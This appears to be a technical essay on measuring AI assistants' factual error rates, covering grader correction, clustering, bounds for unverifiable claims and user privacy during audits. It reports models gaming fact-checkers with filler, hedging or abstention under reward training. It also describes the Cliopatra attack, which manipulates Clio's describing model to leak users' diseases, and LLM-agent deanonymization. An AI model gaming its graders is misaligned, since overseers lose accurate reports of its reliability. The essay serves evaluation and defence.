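Aigazine is not a strong source, but its per-response error rates are close to those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025). OpenAI reported that, with search, 8.8% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers contained errors, compared with 6.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Without search, the rates were 12.7% and 12.0%, so the newer model's advantage shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.7.

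If Aigazine's numbers are right, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1% in four months, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A model update is unlikely to have caused both changes. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it split responses into claims, so GPT-5.2's 0.8% can't be compared with the 4.5% in the original GPT-5 card. With 1.1% of claims wrong, responses would have to average at least 6.6 claims for 7.3% of them to contain an error, and more if some errors were minor or occurred in the same response.

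Four later OpenAI cards are less useful for this purpose because none gives a factual error rate for representative traffic. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card, from March 2026, has no hallucination test among its baseline evaluations. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and its responses 18% less likely to contain an error, but only on prompts where users had flagged errors. The GPT-5.5 comparison also used flagged conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped comparing claims and reported only on whole responses, as it did again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

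Each comparison used conversations chosen because an earlier model had failed on them, so the relative improvements can't be combined into a reliable estimate for ordinary use. Multiplying out a 33% reduction followed by a 23% reduction would suggest that GPT-5.5 makes about half as many false claims as GPT-5.2.

### Weighting errors by severity

A plain count of errors treats a founding date that is one year off the same as an application deadline that is a month late. OpenAI's response rate crudely addresses this by counting major errors in full and ignoring minor ones. OpenAI doesn't define "major" alongside its figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a wrong grant ceiling would count.

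The weights can determine which model looks better. Suppose that in every 100 claims, model A makes six minor errors and model B makes two minor errors and one major one. B makes half as many errors, but A scores better if a major error counts more than four times as much as a minor one.

Evans and colleagues considered a different kind of weighting for *Truthful AI*. A draft protocol that they left out of the paper would have counted "microlies". Their reasoning was that one definitely false statement is a much worse breach than four statements that are each 75% true. Simply adding up the falsity would make the two cases equal, so they proposed raising it to the fourth power:

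weight = f⁴

Here f runs from 0 for an entirely true statement to 1 for a definitely false one. Each statement that is 75% true has a weight of 0.25⁴, or 1/256, so four of them together count 1/64 as much as one definite falsehood.

Confident falsehoods therefore count disproportionately. Suppose the Alder Fund takes anywhere from four to ten weeks to decide. An evaluator might assign these values:

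| Claim | f | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions usually take six weeks | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Decisions take six weeks | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Decisions never take longer than six weeks | 1.0 | 1.00 |

This matches the intuition that getting "never" wrong is worse than getting "usually" wrong. But the exponent is arbitrary, and its inventors called it a best guess. With an exponent of two, the four statements that are 75% true would together count a quarter as much as the definite falsehood, instead of 1/64 as much.

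A more serious problem is that f can reflect the evaluator's ignorance. Suppose an evaluator finds no evidence about 100 claims and gives each an f of 0.5. About 50 of them may be false, but together they count as only about six falsehoods. A model could improve its score by making claims that are hard to check. (The next section covers claims that nobody can settle.)

Raising f to the fourth power also magnifies the effect of the evaluator's judgment. An evaluator who reads "the fund never rejects local schools" as a loose way of saying "rarely" might give it an f of 0.3, while one who reads it literally would give it 1, making the claim count over 120 times as much. On political topics, a biased evaluator could read one side's sweeping claims loosely and the other side's literally.

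The weight also doesn't account for harm, so a wrong founding date stated confidently counts for more than a wrong drug dose stated with a hedge. It seems better to publish separate error counts for each level of potential harm to the user and let readers choose their own weights.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Every measured error rate includes the grader's own mistakes. An auditor can correct for them using two numbers. The grader's sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true error rate, the share of claims that the grader flags is:

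p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models, and adds a way to calculate confidence intervals.

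Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.84 flags 600 of 10,000 claims, or 6%. The true error rate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms among the 600 flags | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 7.1% |
| 0.98 | 190 | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 494 | 1.3% |
| 0.94 | 600 | 0% |

Specificity matters so much because most claims are true, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many of them. Sensitivity matters less: lowering it from 0.84 to 0.70 would raise the estimate in the second row only from 4.9% to 5.9%. If the auditor's estimate of specificity is below 0.94, the formula gives a negative error rate, which is a sign that the estimate of the grader's accuracy is wrong for this traffic.

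People have to check many claims to measure specificity well enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. In an audit that flagged 6% of claims, those figures would give a corrected error rate of 3.3%. If GPT-5.4 had misjudged one more of the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be 2.1%.

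If specificity were measured at 0.98 on 1,000 true claims, its sampling error alone would leave the estimated error rate uncertain between about 3.8% and 5.9%. Checking those claims would cost about $7,500 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid.

The correction also needs a grader that does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the grader is only slightly better, the denominator is very small, so small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the estimate.

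### Why precision doesn't carry over

A grader's precision varies with how common errors are, so the 81% that OpenAI measured for its deception monitor on a test set may not hold in production, where the monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. The size of the gap depends on the unreported share of deceptive cases in the test set. With the monitor's recall (another name for sensitivity) of 84%, each possible share implies a specificity, and so a corrected rate for production:

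| Deceptive share of the test set | Implied specificity | Corrected rate in production | Precision in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.3% | Impossible | None |
| 10% | 97.8% | Impossible | None |
| 5% | 99.0% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 2.0% | 81% |

In the first row, the monitor would wrongly flag nearly 20% of honest responses, far more than the 2.1% of all responses it flagged on real traffic. So if half of the test set was deceptive, the monitor must have had a far lower false alarm rate on real traffic than in the test. This is quite possible, since test sets often contain deliberately difficult cases. But it means we can't safely apply the test's precision or specificity to real traffic without checking.

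A safer method is to have people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged claims from the audit itself. If the grader flags 6% of claims, and 68% of the flagged claims and 0.83% of the unflagged ones are false, the estimated error rate is 0.06 × 68% + 0.94 × 0.83%, or 4.9%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method, called PPI++, which starts from the human verdicts and uses the grader to refine them:

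θ = human error rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose people check 1,000 claims and find 5.5% false. The grader flags 6.8% of those claims but only 6.0% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample contains more errors than average. With λ = 1, the auditor subtracts the full difference of 0.8 percentage points, giving an estimate of 4.7%. The auditor chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a grader whose labels rarely match people's has little effect on it.

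### Claims that stand or fall together

A model that misidentifies the Alder Fund may get its founding date, its ceiling and its deadline wrong in the same reply. Those three errors tell the auditor less than three errors from separate conversations would. The usual approximation, for m claims per response and a correlation of ρ between their verdicts, is:

effective number of claims = number of claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

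With seven claims per response and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the divisor is 2.8, so 10,000 claims carry about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. For an error rate of 4.5%, an auditor who ignored the correlation would report a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 4.9%, but the correct interval is 3.8% to 5.2%.

The 0.3 is an illustration, and an auditor would need to estimate the correlation from the data. Claims can also be related across replies, as when a user returns daily to the same mistaken business plan. The auditor should therefore group claims by user where the records allow it, and by conversation otherwise.

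Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to apply clustered standard errors to tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that the standard error can more than triple when researchers account for repeated answers to the same question. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as losing eight ninths of the data.

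A confidence interval should also include the uncertainty about the grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by resampling, and an audit could adapt the method as follows:

1. Draw conversations at random from the audit, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Keep all the claims in each conversation together.
2. Calculate the share of these claims that the grader flagged.
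3. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, varying them as much as the number of human-checked claims warrants.
4. Apply the correction and record the result.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Clustering increases the number of claims needed to detect a small improvement. Suppose a new model lowers the error rate from 4.5% to 4.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 25,500 independent claims from each model. If clustering divides the effective sample size by 2.8, the auditor would need about 71,000 claims from each model, or some 10,000 responses, before allowing for mistakes by the grader.

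### Comparing two models or two months

An error rate can rise while a model improves, because its users have started asking about harder subjects. In this invented example, medical claims grow from a fifth of the total to half:

| | January: share of claims | January: error rate | June: share of claims | June: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 20% | 8.0% | 50% | 7.0% |
| Everything else | 80% | 3.0% | 50% | 2.5% |
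| All claims | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 4.75% |

The overall rate rose from 4.0% to 4.75%, although the model became more accurate on both subjects. To remove the effect of the change in topics, the auditor can apply the same mix to both months:

adjusted error rate = Σ wₖ × eₖ

Here wₖ is the fixed share of claims on topic k, and eₖ is that month's error rate on it. With January's mix, June's rate is 0.2 × 7.0% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 3.4%, down from 4.0% in January. With June's mix, the rate fell from 5.5% to 4.75%. The rate falls with any mix because both topics improved, but the size of the drop depends on the mix. If one topic had improved and the other had worsened, the choice of mix could determine whether the model seemed better or worse overall. The auditor should therefore fix the mix in advance and publish the rate for each topic.

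This adjustment doesn't account for changes within a topic. People who find that a model answers simple medical questions well may start asking about rare drug interactions, and both kinds of question would still count as medical. Splitting the topics more finely helps, but leaves fewer claims in each group.

Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids much of this problem. OpenAI did this to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, though it measured misbehaviour rather than factual errors. It took conversations from GPT-5.5's users and replayed them with both models, so that any distortion from the replay software would affect both. However, those users may not ask what Sol's users will.

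OpenAI then used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. A paired test is often more sensitive when both models answer the same prompts. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts, with these results:

- Both models make an error on 30 prompts.
- Only the old model makes an error on 25.
- Only the new model makes an error on 10.

The two models' error rates are 5.5% and 4.0%. An unpaired comparison gives a p-value of about 0.11, which most researchers would not call significant. A paired test uses only the 35 prompts on which the models differed. Those prompts split 25 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

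The grader must also stay the same and be equally accurate on both models. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.98 had produced the GPT-5 figures, the corrected rates would be 3.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 13.0% for o3. The reduction would be 77%, compared with 65% in the raw figures, because false alarms make up a larger share of gpt-5-thinking's raw rate. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that reusing one set of human-checked examples for several models assumes that the grader behaves the same way on each. A grader that makes the same factual errors as one of the models would miss more of that model's false claims, so the auditor should check a sample from each model.

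Developers often improve their graders between releases, which can make error rates from different releases impossible to compare fairly. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had changed its replay system too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. An auditor can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of old responses, along with the evidence used to judge them, and grading it again every month. If the error rate on those responses goes from 4% to 3%, the grader has changed, and the auditor should regrade the earlier months before reporting that the model has improved.

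## Claims that cannot be checked and answers that avoid risk

Suppose a grader tries to check 1,000 claims, resolves 700 and finds 35 of those false. The reported error rate depends on how the auditor counts the other 300.

| Treatment of the 300 unresolved claims | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 35 / 700 | 5.0% |
| Count them as true unless something contradicts them | 35 / 1,000 | 3.5% |
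| Count them as false unless something supports them | 335 / 1,000 | 33.5% |

FActScore uses the last rule, since it credits only facts that Wikipedia supports. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a version of VeriScore that uses the second rule. Two auditors could therefore judge every claim the same way and still publish rates that differ by a factor of almost ten.

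Leaving out unresolved claims assumes that they are false as often as resolved ones, which seems unlikely. Many are unresolved because they are obscure, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that models are especially prone to invent arbitrary facts that rarely appear in their training text, such as an ordinary person's birthday. Few web pages will mention those facts either, so they are also hard to check. Local claims, such as the opening hours of a village office, have the same problem.

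Other unresolved claims are probably true more often than average. For example, "The fund values community involvement" is so vague that hardly anything could refute it. Private claims could be true more or less often than average, because the model may have copied them from the user or made them up. Nobody seems to have measured how often unresolved claims are false, although they are common. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not settle 29% of the claims they checked.

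### Worst-case bounds

Without that measurement, an auditor can still work out the lowest and highest possible error rates. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the method, which economists use when some outcomes in a survey or trial are missing. If u is the share of unresolved claims that are false, then:

error rate = (share resolved × error rate among resolved) + (share unresolved × u)

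In the example, this is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × u. Since u is between 0 and 1, the error rate is between 3.5% and 33.5%. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of claims left unresolved, here 30 percentage points. As with missing conversations, a bigger sample doesn't narrow the gap.

Leaving claims out relies on an assumption that statisticians call "missing at random". Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for observational data, and that researchers adopt it because they feel pressure to report a single number. The statistician William Cochran helped propose an alternative in 1954, a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers, but later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful.

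Cochran has a point, since nobody could choose a model knowing only that its rate of false claims is between 3.5% and 33.5%. But the bounds can show when a comparison is fragile. Suppose the grader resolves 700 of model A's 1,000 claims and finds 5% of them false, and resolves 850 of model B's 1,000 and finds 6% false. A looks more accurate. But if the same share of unresolved claims is false for both models, B is more accurate whenever that share is above about 11%. At 20%, for example, A's overall rate is 9.5% and B's is 8.1%.

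### Narrowing the bounds

The most reliable remedy is to spend much more on a few of the unresolved claims. The auditor draws 60 of the 300 at random and has people email the fund, order archived documents or consult a specialist. Suppose they settle 48 of the 60 and find six false. The other 12 could be true or false, so between 6 and 18 of the 60 are false. That puts u between 10% and 30%, and the overall error rate between 6.5% and 12.5%. Allowing for sampling error widens the overall range to about 4% to 16%, which is still far narrower than before. Even at ten times the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, the extra work would cost $4,500.

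The staff have to draw the 60 claims at random. If they picked the ones that looked easiest to settle, they would again leave out the obscure claims. They won't be able to check some claims however much money they spend, because only the user knows the answer.

It also helps to record why each claim is unresolved. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's results were missing because of careless data collection and others for reasons that might depend on their HIV status. Assuming that the careless losses were random narrowed the bounds. In the audit, perhaps 100 of the 300 claims are unresolved only because the search service was down. If the failures were unrelated to the claims, the auditor can drop those 100 and calculate the bounds from the other 900:

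- lowest rate: 35 / 900 = 3.9%
- highest rate: 235 / 900 = 26.1%

Rerunning the failed searches would be even better, if the evidence is still online. The assumption that losses are random also needs care. The Malawi study treats people who had moved away as a random loss, but they may well differ from those who stayed. Similarly, searches may time out more often on claims that need many searches.

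Manski describes another approach, which combines groups that should have the same underlying rate. An auditor could divide the claims at random between two teams with different skills:

| | Claims resolved | False among resolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 850 of 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% to 21.8% |
| Team 2 | 900 of 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% to 13.6% |

Because the claims were randomly assigned to the two teams, both sets should have nearly the same true error rate. That rate must fall within both teams' ranges, so it lies between 6.8% and 13.6%. This reasoning would not work if one set came from English conversations and the other from Hindi ones, because the true rates could easily differ. It also assumes that every verdict is correct. If the samples were large and the two ranges did not overlap, at least one team would be making mistakes.

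### Saying less

A model affects its own error rate by choosing what to assert. If it isn't sure when the Alder Fund began, it can say so, leave the date out, or write that the fund "may have begun in 2019", which would be hard to call false even if the year was 2017. Each option lowers the risk of an error without the model knowing anything more about the fund.

OpenAI gives a clear example, using two of its smaller models on the difficult trivia questions of SimpleQA.

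| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it was wrong almost three times as often because it guessed on nearly everything. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. The newer model is better if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

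OpenAI uses these figures to argue that tests should penalise confident errors more than abstentions, because a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. An audit of claims has the opposite bias and rewards abstaining. "I don't know" makes no factual claim about the subject, so the audit would leave out the 52% of questions on which gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained. It would count only the questions each model attempted, on which gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong 54% of the time (26 / 48) and o4-mini 76% (75 / 99). The audit would correctly rank gpt-5-thinking-mini above o4-mini, but it would also favour a model that declined every question except the easiest one.

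### Saying more, but nothing risky

Adding trivially true claims has the same effect on the error rate as saying less. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised a model's FActScore from 54% to 83% by training it to fill biographies with statements such as that a footballer "is a professional football player" and belongs to a squad. Training it to repeat easy facts in different words raised the score to 78%. The researchers also falsified about half of the supported facts in sound biographies and appended filler. With enough filler, the corrupted versions outscored the originals.

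Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It removes any claim that another one already implies, then favours those that are informative. To measure this, Core starts from a list of things that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "X is a person", and estimates how probable a claim is given that list:

informativeness = −log P(claim | what is true of nearly everyone)

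Suppose almost every fund decides within a year, but only a tenth decide in five to seven weeks. "Decisions take less than a year" would score about 0, and "decisions take five to seven weeks" would score 2.3. With Core, the score for ordinary biographies dropped only from 54% to 50%, while the score for uninformative ones fell to 36% and for repetitive ones to 22%.

This would be harder to apply in an audit than it was for Jiang and colleagues, who could write one list of obvious statements for all biographies. Ordinary conversations would need different lists for grant applications, recipes and tax questions. What is obvious also depends on the user. A first-time applicant might learn something from "most funds want a budget", but an experienced fundraiser wouldn't.

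### Measures to publish beside the error rate

An auditor can expose most of these strategies by publishing other figures alongside the error rate. Each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests the model declines to answer | Abstention | Whether the model knew the answer |
| Correct claims per response | Short or empty answers | Whether the claims are relevant, and whether the user wanted a short answer |
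| Informativeness of each claim | Filler and repetition | Specific facts about the wrong subject |
| Gap in accuracy between plain and hedged claims | Hedging everything | Claims left out altogether |
| Share of claims left unresolved | Vague or obscure assertions | Vague claims that a grader marks as true |
| Coverage of what the user needed | A missing answer | Needs that nobody put on the list |

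Coverage is the hardest of these to measure and probably the most valuable. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many planets there are. One reply describes the planets at length but never gives the number. Almost everything in it is true, so it scores about as well as a reply that answers the question.

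To test this more widely, they took model answers to 6,733 questions and had another model remove the most important piece of information from each, or make it false. Removing it left the FActScore about the same. Even making it false lowered the score by only 5% to 7%, because the altered fact was one of more than 20 in a typical answer. Their alternative is to have a model list the facts that a good answer needs, using documents about the question, and to mark some of them as vital. Coverage is then:

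coverage = vital facts that the response contains / all vital facts for the request

This measure did fall when the key fact was missing. For the Alder Fund, the vital facts might be the ceiling, the deadline and the rule that applicants must match every dollar. An assistant that left out the matching rule would cover two of the three.

Wanner and colleagues worked with questions, whose wording makes it fairly clear what the user wants. But someone who asks for help with a cover letter may not know what they need, so a grader listing what the response should cover has to guess. A list based on web documents may also include facts the model had no way of knowing, and low coverage then reflects honest ignorance.

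### Training against the graders

If a company trains a model to score well on an audit, any gap in the audit's measures is likely to matter much more. Several groups have trained models against automatic fact-checkers like those an auditor would use, so the effects are partly known.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small Llama model at Meta with a reward that could have three parts. F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the number of all claims:

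reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Changing the weights λ and μ shows what each part does. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

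| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row should worry an auditor because the judge rated this model's answers lowest, even though the model would have improved on both the error rate and the usual check against short answers. A smaller share of its claims were unsupported, and it made more supported claims. The researchers found that it had learned to add general statements that were true but not very relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

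They also report that rewarding accuracy alone can make answers much shorter, although that did not happen in this comparison. It did happen on one test when Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model only for truthfulness. On questions based on Wikipedia articles, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 44% to 72%, but its recall, which reflects how many correct facts it supplied, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Adding a reward for covering a checklist of facts the original model could state brought recall back to 0.68, with 55% of claims correct. On another test, recall stayed about the same when only truthfulness was rewarded.

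More accurate answers don't have to be worse, though. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model on real WildChat requests with an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 if it found any. Adding filler doesn't raise this reward, because it can't make up for an error. When the trained model wrote biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), while wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. A model trained with the VeriScore reward drifted towards bland, high-level statements, and its score on a general test of answer quality dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9.

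The all-or-nothing reward also has weaknesses. When the researchers weakened the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. They also discarded requests for which they found fewer than three web pages, so the model had little training on obscure subjects. Since the checker looked only for contradictions, the reward would not have penalized an invented fact that no page mentioned. If a company trained a model this way, the model's measured error rate could fall partly because more of its false claims were left unresolved.

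### Whether caution is a fault

Publishing a record might change behaviour even if nobody trains on it directly. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) provides some evidence from people. The researchers followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one who had just made a false statement, and a fact-checking organisation published a correction that tagged the politician on Twitter. The corrected politicians made fewer false statements for up to eight weeks afterwards, a drop of more than a quarter of a standard deviation. They said less rather than making more correct statements, and a larger share of what they did say was impossible to check.

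Only ten politicians received a correction, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Politicians can also stay silent more easily than an assistant can, because users will notice if it stops answering. But a company has the same reason as a politician to prefer claims that nobody can mark as false, and it can change a model's behaviour across millions of conversations at once.

One reply is that users may want more caution. Someone asking about a drug dose is better off with "check with a pharmacist" than with a confident wrong number. The models that OpenAI and Chen, Asai and colleagues describe avoided a great many wrong answers while losing very few correct ones, and users seem unlikely to object to that. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) also lets the user set how certain an answer must be. Its model is trained on examples that leave out only the least certain details. At the strictest setting,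 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none of the answers from the other methods tested.

But the evidence that users are content with cautious answers is weak. Language models produced the quality scores in the training experiments, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no humans validated those scores. If users turn out to prefer confident answers, a company whose model is more cautious could get better audit results but lose customers.

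An auditor can at least distinguish useful caution from vagueness by checking which claims a new model no longer makes. "I think the fund pays up to $10,000, but check its page" gives the user the amount and a warning that it may be wrong, while "Grant sizes vary" avoids error by leaving out the amount. Running the same requests through the old and new models would show how many correct claims were lost for each false one avoided. If the new model drops one correct claim for every 20 false ones, most users have gained. If it drops equal numbers of each, whether users have gained depends on how much harm the false claims would have done.

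Training a model against a grader can also make the grader's measured accuracy out of date. Suppose a model makes 50 false claims in every 1,000 and the grader catches 42 of them, a sensitivity of 0.84. Training might eliminate those 42 and leave the eight that the grader misses. The grader would then flag nothing, and the usual correction would put the error rate at zero. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues guarded against this by using different fact-checking models for training and evaluation, but both graders followed the VeriScore method and could miss the same false claims. People therefore need to check a random sample of each new model's unflagged claims.

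## Protecting the people in the transcripts

Graders make mistakes, so people have to check some of their verdicts by reading conversations that users may have thought were private. The audit also copies those conversations, rewrites parts of them and searches the web for what they contain.

Suppose the person applying to the Alder Fund runs a hearing clinic that opened in 2024 in the village of Little Marling, and has told the assistant that the clinic is three months behind on rent.

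| Step of the audit | How it could expose the applicant |
|---|---|
| Collecting | The auditor now holds a second copy of the conversation, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand |
| Reading | A human checker knows the clinic, or the grader belongs to another company, which receives the whole transcript |
| Searching | A search company receives queries about the clinic |
| Storing claims | A list of claims names the clinic after the auditor has deleted the transcript |
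| Publishing | The report quotes the reply as an example, or gives a figure for a very small group |

Decontextualization makes this worse, because the details that make a claim checkable can also identify the user.

| What the assistant wrote | The claim after rewriting |
|---|---|
| It's been open for two years, so it qualifies. | The hearing clinic that opened in Little Marling in 2024 qualifies for an Alder Fund grant. |
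| You're three months behind, so mention that. | The hearing clinic in Little Marling was three months behind on its rent on 12 February 2026. |

The sentences on the left could be about almost anyone. Those on the right are about one clinic, and the second discloses its debts.

The auditor can often avoid this by separating the public part of a claim from the private part. Whether the clinic qualifies depends on a public rule (the fund accepts clinics that have been open for two years) and a private fact (the user's clinic has been open that long). A search can confirm the rule without mentioning the clinic. The grader can check the private fact against the user's own messages and store only the verdict.

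### What the search queries reveal

A series of queries can reveal more than any one of them. "Alder Fund maximum grant" is harmless, but if the same grader searches for "hearing clinic grants" and "Little Marling commercial rent" a few seconds later, the search company could work out who is applying and why. Mixing the queries from thousands of conversations and sending them in random order makes them harder to connect. The grader can also search only for the fund's name, download its pages and look for the $10,000 on its own computer.

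Neither method helps when the name itself is the secret. For those claims, the auditor can search a copy of the web stored on the auditor's own machines, so that no query goes to an outside service. A copy made in February also shows what the fund paid in February. But it may not include a small fund's website, and it can't show how a prediction turned out. Sensitive claims that remain unresolved widen the worst-case bounds on the error rate, by five percentage points if they make up 5% of all claims.

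### Removing identifiers

Most holders of transcripts start by deleting names, addresses and numbers. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that WildChat's creators did this with Presidio, a Microsoft tool, and spaCy, a program that recognises names in text. They also replaced each IP address with a code. Researchers could still use the codes and browser details to infer which conversations came from the same user, and so link that person's grant application to their medical question.

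The software missed many deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, which *Trust No Bot* (2024) found and reported to the dataset's maintainers. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found names, email addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers in an older collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension. Many users had pasted in whole tables of data, which can contain information about people who never agreed to share it.

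Better software would catch more passport numbers, but details that identify someone only in combination are harder to remove. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that participants agreed to have their anonymised chats shared, but that the chats were very hard to anonymise. One participant had become an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a company in 2023. Even if the course's topic and the company's name were masked, someone could still identify the participant with a web search.

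AI agents can now do that searching cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and removed anything that directly identified them. An agent with web search named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. These people had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most. A second test, closer to an audit, used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists about their use of AI. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists it tried, but the researchers had to judge those matches by hand, so the exact number is uncertain.

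A transcript can reveal a lot about a user even when nobody can name them. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of all the messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, then had a model guess each person's traits from the rest. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names were also removed, and if they weren't, the country would be much easier to guess. Wrong guesses can also harm users if someone believes them, and the model misclassified half of the women as men.

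### Publishing only totals

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study conversations without reading them. It works in four steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
2. A program groups similar answers, and drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
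3. A second model writes a short description of each group.
4. A third model reads the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

If an auditor asks a question with fixed answers, such as whether a reply reports an action that is missing from the tool calls, the system simply counts the answers. *Clio* (2024) explains that it uses several imperfect layers of privacy protection because mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

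Even when a system suppresses groups below a minimum size, readers can sometimes work out what was suppressed from the figures that remain. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations that a model has sorted by the user's frustration. If the published figures are 70% "low" and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high", even though the system suppressed that group.

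A larger problem is that an attacker can fill a group with fake users. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They planted conversations that drew a target conversation into the same group and manipulated the model that wrote the group's description. The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. For each target, the attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

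When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack found the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone. Other models leaked more, up to 81%. A cautious version of the attack named a disease only when the description clearly revealed one. It worked less often as the number of conversations grew. These figures are for Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms:

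| Conversations analysed | Targets whose disease the attack revealed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Even at 100,000 conversations, every disease the attack named was correct. Across four families of models, the attack extracted diseases from 163 descriptions, and Clio's last layer, a model that checks for private information, flagged none of them. Its reasons were often that age and gender are common facts and that no description contained a name.

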